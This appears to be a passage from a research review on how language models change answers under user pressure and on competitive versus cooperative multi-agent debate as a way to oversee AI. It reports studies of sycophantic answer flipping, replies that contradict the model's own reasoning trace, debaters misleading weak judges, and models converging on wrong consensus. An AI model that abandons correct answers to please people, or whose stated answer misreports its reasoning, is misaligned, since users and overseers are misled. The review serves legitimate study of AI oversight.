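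In a judged debate, an opponent can make up for a debater's bias. The risk of a biased answer is greater when the same model argues and then decides. For example, a user might ask for the strongest case that a drug is safe, then ask in the same conversation whether it really is safe. The model would then answer after a page of one-sided text that no opponent has corrected.

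## What happens to correct answers when someone disputes them

A model that answers a neutral question has no side to defend until someone disagrees with it. People tend to defend what they have said when challenged. Participants studied by Trouche and colleagues, for example, were more lenient with arguments they believed were their own. A sycophantic model would instead abandon its answer. Disputing a model's answers shows which tendency is stronger, and comparing its accuracy before and after shows whether the dispute made it less accurate.

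### "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment of this kind, called FlipFlop. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged the answer with one of five messages that offered no argument. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. It fell by about 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?", three times as much as after "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

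Every model changed its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, yet its accuracy still fell by 6 points. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, loses a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

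A challenge therefore raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For GPT-4, this threshold was at most 74%, and the model's starting accuracy was 88%.

FlipFlop did not test how often models change their answers when asked again without a challenge, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. It also capped replies at 200 tokens, and the typical reply to a challenge was 36 words long, which left little room to work through the question again.

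### Nine judges and six kinds of pressure

*Jagged Judges* includes the missing control. It had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judge whether chatbots' replies were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a passage, and whether replies to political prompts hedged or refused. The material came from six collections, and the models used both a yes-or-no scale and a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks. On the five-point scale, a judgment counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

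For the control, the researchers repeated the same request, added random characters that the judge was supposed to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. These controls changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. They then applied six kinds of pressure for up to ten turns each. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine judges, for the least and most affected tasks.

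| Pressure | What the judge reads | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | A request to reconsider | 10–45% |
| Counterargument | A case for the opposite verdict | 2–44% |
| Expert authority | A similar case, credited to an expert | 4–47% |
| False consensus | Three cases, credited to independent reviewers | 19–71% |
| Mixture | The four messages above, in random order | 16–64% |
| Adaptive persuader | New arguments from a model that reads the judge's replies | 62–91% |

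The paper's headline range for scripted pressure is 25% to 71%. These figures match the effect of the false consensus on yes-or-no verdicts about toxicity (25%) and AI authorship (71%), so the range reflects differences between tasks more than between models. Some scripted messages had no more effect than the control.

The range for the adaptive persuader counts a verdict as changed if any of three different models, each trying separately, persuaded the judge. A single persuader had changed about half the verdicts by the tenth turn. It kept changing more verdicts throughout, whereas repeating the milder scripted messages changed almost no further verdicts after the second turn.

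Most of these messages contained arguments, so we can't attribute all the changes to being contradicted. The message expressing mild doubt contained none. The first time it appeared, it changed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts, roughly twice the rate in the control, but only 0.5% of ratings on the five-point scale.

When the right verdict was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under the first five pressures were from right to wrong, rising to 70% under the adaptive persuader. Changes from wrong to right were significantly more common than the reverse in only 3 of 60 combinations of task and pressure. Accuracy therefore fell, but this doesn't show that the judges were drawn to wrong verdicts. On a yes-or-no task, a judge that starts 75% right and then changes verdicts at random will make 75% of its changes from right to wrong.

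The choice of borderline cases inflates some of the figures. In a repeat of one safety task with an ordinary sample, the scripted pressures changed 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% in the borderline sample. The adaptive persuader's figure stayed at about 70%, so its success doesn't seem to depend on borderline cases, at least on that task.

The models also differed in whether reasoning was turned on. It was off for all five OpenAI and Claude models. It was on for both Gemini models and one version of Grok 4.1, and these three kept their verdicts most often. Averaged over the six pressures, Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without it. A model that reasons before it replies may therefore be much more resistant to pressure than the headline figures suggest.

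### The same argument as a reply and side by side

A user's objection usually combines a new argument with the fact that someone disagrees. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came close to separating the two. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and explained their reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi collected questions on which another model had argued for a different answer. They chose these so that the first model was right on about half and the other model was right on the rest.

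They then presented the other model's argument in two ways. In one, the argument appeared as the user's reply. In the other, the model saw its own earlier argument and the opposing one together in a fresh prompt and had to pick the more accurate one.

Seven of the eight models chose the opposing argument more often when it came as a reply than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. The average was 56% for replies and 44% for side-by-side comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers after a reply but only 43% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and DeepSeek V3's difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

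The table shows the averages, along with those for some shorter replies. The last column applies Lee's rule to them.

| How the opposing answer appeared | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Helps if starting accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Formal reply with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
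| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

Putting the argument in a reply, rather than in a side-by-side comparison, made the models give up 14 more of every 100 right answers but also correct 11 more of every 100 wrong ones. About half the starting answers were wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The rates imply a final accuracy of about 61% after a reply and 62% after a comparison. If the models had been right in 80% of the disagreements, the same rates would have left them at 57% after a reply and 66% after a comparison. The conversational stance can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, but mainly for a model that is usually right when someone disputes its answer.

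This is some evidence that a contested framing matters in itself, because the argument was the same in both versions. However, the versions differed in more than who seemed to be speaking. In the conversation, the opposing argument always came last, and the user told the model to reply with only a letter. A fairer test would give the model equal room to reason in both versions and vary which argument it read last.

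Models changed their answers 85% of the time when told "The answer should be C" and 24% of the time when given a formal message, though both messages contained only an answer and no reason. A model could treat the blunt version as a correction from someone who has the answer key, which would make changing its answer more reasonable than it seems.

The models also responded to the quality of the reasoning. In a sample of 319 disputes with full arguments, a separate model scored both sides. On average, the opposing arguments that succeeded scored slightly higher than the originals, and those that failed scored lower.

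### Reasoning models under repeated challenge

A model that has worked out that 13 × 17 is 221 should be able to defend its answer by showing the calculation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Whenever a model's first answer was right, a simulated user sent eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a wrong answer stated as the user's opinion.

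The models varied widely in how often they abandoned correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer at some point on 30 of the 621 questions it had first answered correctly (5%), while Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664 (52%). When a model did go wrong, the most common pattern was to be wrong for at least two rounds and then return to the right answer. This was true of every model. On a score that penalises early mistakes most heavily, eight of the nine models were steadier than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. Claude 4.5 was the exception, although it had the highest accuracy before the challenges.

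Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate during the challenges than before them, and suggest that the models were recovering from earlier errors. But the researchers challenged only correct answers, so the later scores leave out every question a model first got wrong. The test therefore measures only changes from right answers to wrong ones, and can't show whether the challenges lowered accuracy overall. It also doesn't include a comparison in which the question is repeated neutrally.

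The study sorts the failures into five types:

- *Self-doubt* (338 cases) follows simple questioning or disagreement.
- *Social conformity* (337) follows an appeal to expertise or consensus, or a false agreement such as "I completely agree, the answer is clearly" followed by a wrong option.
- *Emotional susceptibility* (278) follows an insult or an expression of hurt.
- *Reasoning fatigue* (239) describes a model that keeps wavering or gives way near the end.
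- *Suggestion hijacking* (155) follows a wrong answer stated as the user's opinion.

The self-doubt, social conformity, suggestion and emotional labels depend largely on which message came before the failure, so they describe the challenge more than what happened in the model. Suggestion looks rare partly because it covers only one of the eight messages. It accounts for 155 failures per message, compared with about 169 for self-doubt, 139 for emotional appeals and 112 for social conformity. "Fatigue" describes a pattern of answers, and a model could waver in the same way for other reasons.

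### Right reasoning, wrong answer

When a model abandons a correct answer, its reasoning may have changed too, or only its reply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They again used eight challenges and recorded each model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought). A separate copy of Qwen3-32B read each trace and reported the answer the trace reached. It wasn't shown the question or the correct answer, so it couldn't simply fill in the right one.

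In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its reasoning trace and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

With thinking mode on, the model's trace still reached the right answer in 51% of the cases where its reply first went wrong on general-knowledge questions, and in 50% on harder academic ones. The rate was lower on arithmetic problems (32%), where the final answer is just the last step of the calculation. With thinking off, it was 13% on the general-knowledge questions and 15% on the academic ones.

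On general-knowledge questions, thinking reduced the share of right answers the model ever abandoned from 30% to 12%. Failures in which the trace no longer reached the right answer fell from about 26% of right answers to 6%, while failures in which the trace was correct but the final answer was wrong rose slightly, from about 4% to 6%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. The overall rates suggest a more favourable reading, because thinking prevented most of the failures in which the trace itself went wrong, and the mismatches make up a large share of the remaining failures.

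The pattern differed across models, though the other samples are small. GPT-OSS-20B also writes its reasoning separately from its reply, and its reasoning trace was still right in 12 of 14 first failures on general knowledge and 9 of 17 on academic questions. For Gemma 4 31B, run with its thinking mode off and told to reason within its reply, the reasoning was still right in 4 of 21 and 2 of 9. A separate reasoning stage may make it possible for the reply to be wrong when the reasoning is right, but a comparison of three different models can't establish that.

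GPT-4o checked the traces for 100 of the mismatches. It read the same conclusion in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. In the tonsil example, the trace also attributes the original answer to the user, so some mismatches may come from confusion about who said what.

Another test measured which answer the model was most likely to give if it had to respond as soon as its reasoning ended. This was the correct letter in 84% of the mismatches, so the error seems to enter while the model composes its reply. But telling the model to rewrite its answer to match its trace reduced accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, this instruction changed 56% of the answers it was applied to from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right, perhaps because a trace written under pressure also discusses the user's wrong answer.

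A mismatch is a useful warning for anyone checking a model's work. But many users see only the reply, so they can't distinguish this failure from a model honestly reconsidering.

### When a challenge improves accuracy

Lee found that the same challenge could help or hurt depending on how much the model could write before answering again. Lee gave small open models from two families multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Replies were limited to 96 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others.

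| Model and questions | Change in accuracy, short reply | Change in accuracy, long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic | −2.6 points | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | −0.1 points | +3.9 points |

With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers to the academic questions, up from 12%. It also lost 14% of its right answers, up from 8%, but the corrections outweighed the losses. In a fourth comparison, the model OLMo 2 also did better with longer replies, though its gains were small enough to be due to chance.

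This experiment can't show that the disagreement caused the gain in accuracy, because the models gave their first answers as a single letter, with no reasoning, and the long reply was their first chance to reason. A polite request to work through the question, which Lee didn't test, might have helped just as much, or more, because it would not have hinted that the first answer was wrong. The experiment does show that a dispute need not reduce accuracy when the model has room to reason.

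It also means the older experiments may have made giving in look more harmful than it would be for a model with time to think. FlipFlop kept replies short, Kim and Khashabi's formal challenges asked for a single letter, and most of the judges at Meta had reasoning turned off. But time to think doesn't always help, as Claude 4.5's results showed.

### Surrender instead of stubbornness

In motivated reasoning, people usually hold on to their existing views. Schwardmann's debaters kept most of their bias after an hour of hearing the other side. The models in these experiments more often failed by giving up correct answers, sometimes without hearing any argument and sometimes when their own reasoning still supported the original answer. This readiness to give way can also make a group of models agree too early.

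None of these models was told to win, so the results don't show how a model assigned a side would treat a sound rebuttal. They do make it unlikely that taking a position alone causes a model to reason like a committed advocate. For an ordinary user, the practical danger of arguing with a chatbot is that it will agree too easily.

Models show some tendency to keep their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. In some versions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in others they replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

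But it also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right should drop to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%,

so it should keep its answer, with less confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that models overreacted to disagreement compared with calculations of this kind, and that agreement moved them much less. A model can therefore favour its own answer when nobody objects and still abandon it too readily when somebody does.

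Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models give up correct answers to please the user. They took questions that four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The claim swayed the models about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the user. Models also followed false claims from other sources, and more often if the source seemed reliable.

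These results suggest that models abandon correct answers partly because they tend to accept whatever is said in a conversation. This tendency could still have come from training that rewarded pleasing raters, since a habit learned that way could persist when there is no user to please. But if the tendency is general, an opponent in a debate could trigger it as easily as a customer could.

### What a model that never yields would lose

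Training a model never to change its answers would preserve its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. By Lee's rule, refusing to change is the better policy only when the starting accuracy is above the threshold. If Qwen3-4B had never changed its answers, it would have missed a gain of 5.7 points on the academic questions. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, where models began about half right, accuracy would have been about 12 points lower if they had refused to change.

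Current models that resist users also tend to resist better evidence. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and these were paired with a claim for the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but when a credible source made the same suggestion, it followed only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Neither model distinguished well between a trustworthy source and an unsupported opinion, since Sonnet usually followed both and Opus rarely followed either.

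Training a model to keep its right answers under unsupported pressure can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones when shown real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports results from training small open models this way. On a fact-checking task, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up under such pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points after training. The share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim.

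The trade-off can be avoided. On questions about little-known people and works, the same training reduced unwarranted surrender by 41.9 points and increased corrections by about 10 points. Training Llama on both skills improved both on three of the four sets of questions, though this worked less well for some other models. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had found that models trained only to resist became bad at accepting correct arguments, and that models trained to do both were the most accurate overall.

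## Competitive and cooperative discussion compared on the same questions

Disputing a model's answer usually changes other things too, including what the conversation contains and how much chance the model gets to reconsider. Some experiments come closer to isolating the dispute by giving the same models the same questions and telling them either to win or to find the right answer together. Felton and colleagues made this comparison with schoolchildren, who wrote better arguments when they were trying to agree.

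### Turning disagreement up and down

Early experiments varied how strongly the models should disagree. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had two copies of GPT-3.5 debate puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, with a third copy as judge. One puzzle asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Debate raised accuracy on 200 such puzzles from 26% to 37%, while a majority vote among several separate answers reached 29.5%.

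On a translation task, the same researchers varied how strongly the prompt told the debaters to disagree. Some disagreement helped. But when the prompt required disagreement on every point, the debaters almost always complied, and the translations were worse than with a milder instruction.

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", with different values of X, to a system in which a second model normally contradicts the first, whether or not the first is right. Without this instruction, the system's final answers were on average less accurate than the first model's opening answers. Asking for high agreement improved its accuracy on medical licensing questions by about 15% and took it from the worst of the tested systems to the best. On 50 trick arithmetic puzzles, strong disagreement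 worked better.

Lee's rule for disputed answers explains most of this. Automatic opposition helps when the first answer is usually wrong and hurts when it is usually right. GPT-3.5 got about 60% of the medical questions right, but only about a quarter of Liang's puzzles. The best amount of disagreement therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the model, and these results are weak evidence of what it would be for a current model.

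Later comparisons of whole systems tend to favor non-adversarial ones. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that an adversarial protocol often did worse than a single model, and consistently worse than a non-adversarial protocol that combines several perspectives. It attributes this to "divergent noise", a term that describes the problem more than it explains it. Such systems also differ in many ways besides tone. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, researchers have mostly chosen their designs by convention rather than systematic comparison.

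### Three goals for the same two models

Chen and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons. They had two different models decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The responses came from three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered. Each task had 140 responses, about 62% of which contained an error.

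The comparison covers the three protocols introduced earlier. Competitive models argue for opposite verdicts before a judge, and consensus-seeking models revise their answers until they agree. In the cooperative protocol, each model still has an answer to defend, but both are instructed to test the two answers equally, concede valid points and admit a possible weakness in their own case. One of the two debating models also acts as the judge.

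The main measure is the F2 score. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall (*R*) is the share of errors that get flagged. Then

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

multiplied here by 100. It counts recall more heavily than precision, because a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first model in each row also served as the judge.

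| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The competitive protocol scored lowest every time, by a wide margin. The protocols that had models seek agreement or truth scored within three points of each other, so telling the models to win mattered far more than which of those two goals they pursued. The competitive score also depended more on the judge. With the same two debaters, it rose by nine points when Llama judged instead of GPT-4o-mini, while the cooperative score hardly changed.

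Cooperation helped only when each model had useful knowledge the other lacked. A weak partner could lower the pair's score below what the better model scored alone, as Mistral Small did when paired with GPT-4o-mini. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini also scored slightly lower together than one did alone.

### How much of the gap is a readiness to flag

These scores need careful interpretation, because a judge could get an F2 of about 89 by flagging every response as containing an error without reading any of them. That is higher than every average in the table. F2 is meant to reward caution, but when most responses contain errors, it also rewards flagging everything.

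Chen and colleagues also report the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. From the two scores together, we can calculate how many errors a judge caught and how many false alarms it raised. Here are the counts they imply for one run on the maths task, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama debating and GPT-4o-mini judging.

| Method | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | F2 | Accuracy |
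|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67% |
| Cooperative | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 66% |
| Consensus-seeking | 86 | 48 | 89.2 | 65% |
| Competitive | 56 | 28 | 64.8 | 58% |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62% |

The cooperative judge flagged 135 of the 140 responses. Compared with the competitive judge, it caught 31 more errors and raised 20 more false alarms. If the competitive judge had flagged another 51 responses at random, it would have caught about 28 more errors. So competition made this judge much less likely to flag a response, but hardly worse at telling good responses from bad ones. The same pair's scores on the other two tasks imply much the same.

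The rules of the competition may explain the reluctance. The competitive protocol requires a debate about every response, even when both models agree from the start. The models initially disagreed on only about 25% to 40% of responses, depending on the pair, so in most debates one model had to argue against its own verdict. Because these models judge most responses faulty, this would usually add an argument for "no error" that contradicted both models' initial verdicts.

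In other results, competition reduced accuracy. When Llama judged a discussion between itself and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the implied accuracy on the maths task was 74% after cooperation and 53% after competition. Llama alone would have scored 68%. Cooperation therefore helped Llama, the weaker model, but R1 alone would have scored 80%.

Competition also lowers accuracy on ordinary maths problems, where a model's readiness to flag doesn't affect the score. Chen and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a set of school word problems and varied how many times the system could call a model per question. When the models competed, 88% of the verdicts were correct with four calls, 47% with eight and 56% with sixteen. When they cooperated, accuracy stayed at 90% or just above, about the same as Qwen alone.

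### When arguments carry no information

Chen and colleagues use an economic model called cheap talk to explain why competition fails. In this model, sending a message has no direct consequences for the sender, who cares only about how the listener reacts. A debater who wants to win will say whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

Suppose both debaters would say they had checked 221 carefully and were certain of their answer, whichever side they were on. A sensible judge would learn nothing from these claims and would ignore them. If the judge is going to ignore the debaters, neither gains by saying anything more useful. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because no player can do better by changing tactics alone.

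Let *R*₀ be the error rate of an ideal judge who sees the models' initial answers but no debate. In a babbling equilibrium the judge's error rate stays at *R*₀. An ideal judge can always disregard the debate, so it can't get any worse than that either. Chen and colleagues conclude that

*V*(cooperative) ≤ *V*(consensus) ≤ *V*(competitive) = *R*₀,

where *V* is the judge's error rate under each protocol. Consensus-seeking falls in the middle because it discards disagreements that might have helped the judge.

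The ordering is less informative than it looks because *V* is the error rate in the worst equilibrium for competition, but in the best equilibrium for the other two protocols. For example, an ideal judge might be wrong 30% of the time without a debate, and both competition and cooperation might reduce this to 10% at best. The formula would then compare 30% for competition with 10% for cooperation and rank cooperation first, even though the two protocols had the same potential. Chen and colleagues prove that wanting to win doesn't guarantee useful arguments. They acknowledge that other researchers have found competitive debates that did inform the judge.

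The theoretical model also assumes that cooperative debaters are rewarded for the information they provide. In the experiments, the language models received different prompts but no rewards. The experiments are partly meant to test whether a prompt can give a language model the goal of providing information.

Cheap talk also fits some disputes better than others. If a debater writes 13 × 17 = 221, the judge can check it, and an opponent can't support a different answer with a calculation that passes the same check. Irving and colleagues designed debate to end in claims the judge can check this way. The babbling equilibrium is a greater worry when the judge can't check anything and has to rely on how confident each side sounds.

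The model also cannot explain why competition would leave a judge worse off than no debate at all, since an ideal judge would ignore a useless debate. Competition can do that only if the judge can be fooled, for instance by the invented evidence and overconfidence mentioned earlier. An independent rater in Chen's study also found that competitive debaters made the largest share of claims that the evidence contradicted.

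### Letting the advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the debaters switch sides. Their method, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from human mediation. Two models answer a hard multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points in conflict and judges which model has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker model gives the final verdict. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for all five turns.

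The researchers took questions from three expert-level tests and kept only the 620 on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. They used two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, for 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test. The table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | All 12 |
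|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Independent advice from both | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the stronger adviser | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Judges scored 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate, and Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations. On each question, one adviser was right and the other was wrong, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, which debate did not beat.

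Debate also did worse than letting both advisers make their cases without replying to each other, beating that condition in only 4 of 12 combinations. In both conditions, each adviser argued at length for its own answer, and one of them was wrong. Debate added an exchange between the advisers, and for these judges that exchange did more harm than good.

A judge who always sided with the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than with Disagreement Resolution. But an overseer may not know which adviser is stronger, so the cooperative method can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on questions that each adviser got right about half the time, so that favouring one of them would not help. Averaged over the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%, so the cooperating advisers moved towards the truth more often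 than not.

How often the models changed their answers depended on the pair. GPT-4o gave up its answer on 86% of the turns when it was right and 87% of the turns when it was wrong, so it was deferring to Claude almost regardless of who was right. Kimi K2 gave up 27% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so its changes of mind carried some information about which answer was right. This fits the table, where only Kimi's pair gained much over independent advice. On the hardest test, discussions between GPT-4o and Claude produced right verdicts less than 40% of the time, compared with more than 56% for independent advice.

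Stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Jiang and colleagues used the first pair of advisers, added GPT-4 as a judge, and ranked the judges on each test by their unaided performance. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two groups.

A small formula shows why the judge's ability would matter this way. Suppose a judge who hears both sides picks the right one with probability *q*. After a debate, the verdict is right with probability *q*. After Disagreement Resolution it is right with probability

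*T* + *Uq*,

where *T* is the chance that the advisers agree on the right answer and *U* is the chance that they never agree. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every test, so *U* is tiny and the result is close to *T*, whoever is judging. Debate therefore wins once *q* exceeds *T*. A judge who can follow the argument gets more from a debate, and one who can't is better off waiting for the advisers to settle it.

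### What else changed along with the goal

Both comparisons vary more than the instruction to win. The biggest difference in Jiang's experiment is that advisers may concede under Disagreement Resolution, the cooperative format, but not under debate, where someone defends a wrong answer to the end of every discussion. Some or all of the benefit could come from permission to concede rather than from the friendlier goal. An experiment could separate the two by telling some models to win but letting them concede, and telling others to cooperate but holding them to their first answers.

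Chen's cooperative debaters keep an assigned answer, which suggests that having a side is not enough to cause the damage. But they are allowed to say that the other answer is right, and their prompt also asks for quotations that a program checks against the source, their level of confidence, and a possible flaw in their own argument. The protocol skips the discussion when the models agree at the start.

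Chen and colleagues tested these explanations. With Llama as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as its partner, removing all three extra features lowered the cooperative F2 only from 86.2 to 85.6, compared with 80.2 for the same pair under competition. Skipping the debate when the models already agreed improved the competitive protocol, but it still scored below the cooperative one with every pair, even when the cooperative models had to discuss every case. A difference therefore remains after these controls, but it is smaller than the main results suggest, and the tests measure it in F2, which has the weakness described above.

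The evidence so far supports the claim that forcing a model to keep defending an answer, and telling it to win, can make a weak judge's verdicts much less accurate. It doesn't show that the debaters themselves reason worse. The competitive models might still have given the right answer if asked privately afterwards, but nobody tested this.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Cooperative discussion can also fail. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three models that answered a question, read each other's reasoning over two rounds and then voted. The prompt offered the other models' reasoning "as additional advice" and didn't mention winning. The study used ten groups drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions, and compared each group's votes before and after the discussion.

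Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Several of these losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the largest are not. A group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals fell from 66% to 59% on the same test, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%. On school maths, discussion raised accuracy in six of the ten groups, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a judgment about common sense.

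Wynn and colleagues found that models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model shared it. Deferring to a majority is sensible if the others are at least as reliable, but here two weak models could outvote a strong one. This resembles how models gave in to users, as described earlier.

To make the models focus on accuracy, the researchers tried a prompt that promised a payoff for each right answer and told the models to maximise it. Corrupting flips did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common. An instruction to be accurate doesn't give a model a better way to recognise the right answer. Chen's cooperative prompt also tells the models which checks to make, which may be why it did better than simply seeking consensus.

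Disagreement Resolution has the same weakness, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The judge almost never overruled advisers who agreed. GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all of the wrong verdicts must therefore come from advisers who had agreed on a wrong answer. On each of these questions, one adviser had started with the right answer, so each wrong consensus means that this adviser abandoned it.

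Competitive discussion can't fail in this way because neither side is allowed to give in. This keeps the right answer in front of the judge, but the drawback is that a wrong answer stays there too.

### Criticism without a fixed side

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that, on questions with known answers, discussion between models does not consistently outperform one well-prompted model or a vote among separate attempts that use the same total compute. But some discussions help a good deal, and one of the better examples is openly critical.

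*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In the paper's example, the question is whether talent affects how hard students at elite colleges work. Talent and hard work each help people get in, and among those admitted, the more talented students tend to work less hard. This pattern would appear even if neither affected the other, because an applicant with little talent must have worked hard to be admitted. A careless reader would take the pattern as evidence that talent affects effort.

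One model answers first. A second looks for flaws in the first model's reasoning but may agree if it finds none. If they disagree, each tries to persuade the other for up to two more turns in total, and either may concede. There is no judge. The models were Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters.

Accuracy rose during the discussion from 78.0% to 87.5% when DeepSeek answered first, and from 84.2% to 89.4% when Qwen did. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On those questions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 80.0% and Qwen's from 71.5% to 80.4%. Answers changed from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong, even though DeepSeek often replied to criticism with little more than "yes" or "no".

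These results are evidence against the idea that opposition by itself damages reasoning. The models attacked each other's arguments and tried to persuade each other, and they ended up more accurate. However, they did not have to defend a particular answer. The questions also suit criticism, because each has a formal solution in which a critic can find a specific mistake.

It's less clear that the criticism caused the improvement. A second model worked on every question, and the study didn't compare this with having that model politely give its own answer or having the first model try again. Vamosi and Forkert tested only one pair of models and didn't test the method with parts removed. They also found that models yielded more readily to a confident opponent, even though the models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a persuasive but mistaken partner could mislead them.

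### What cooperation takes for granted

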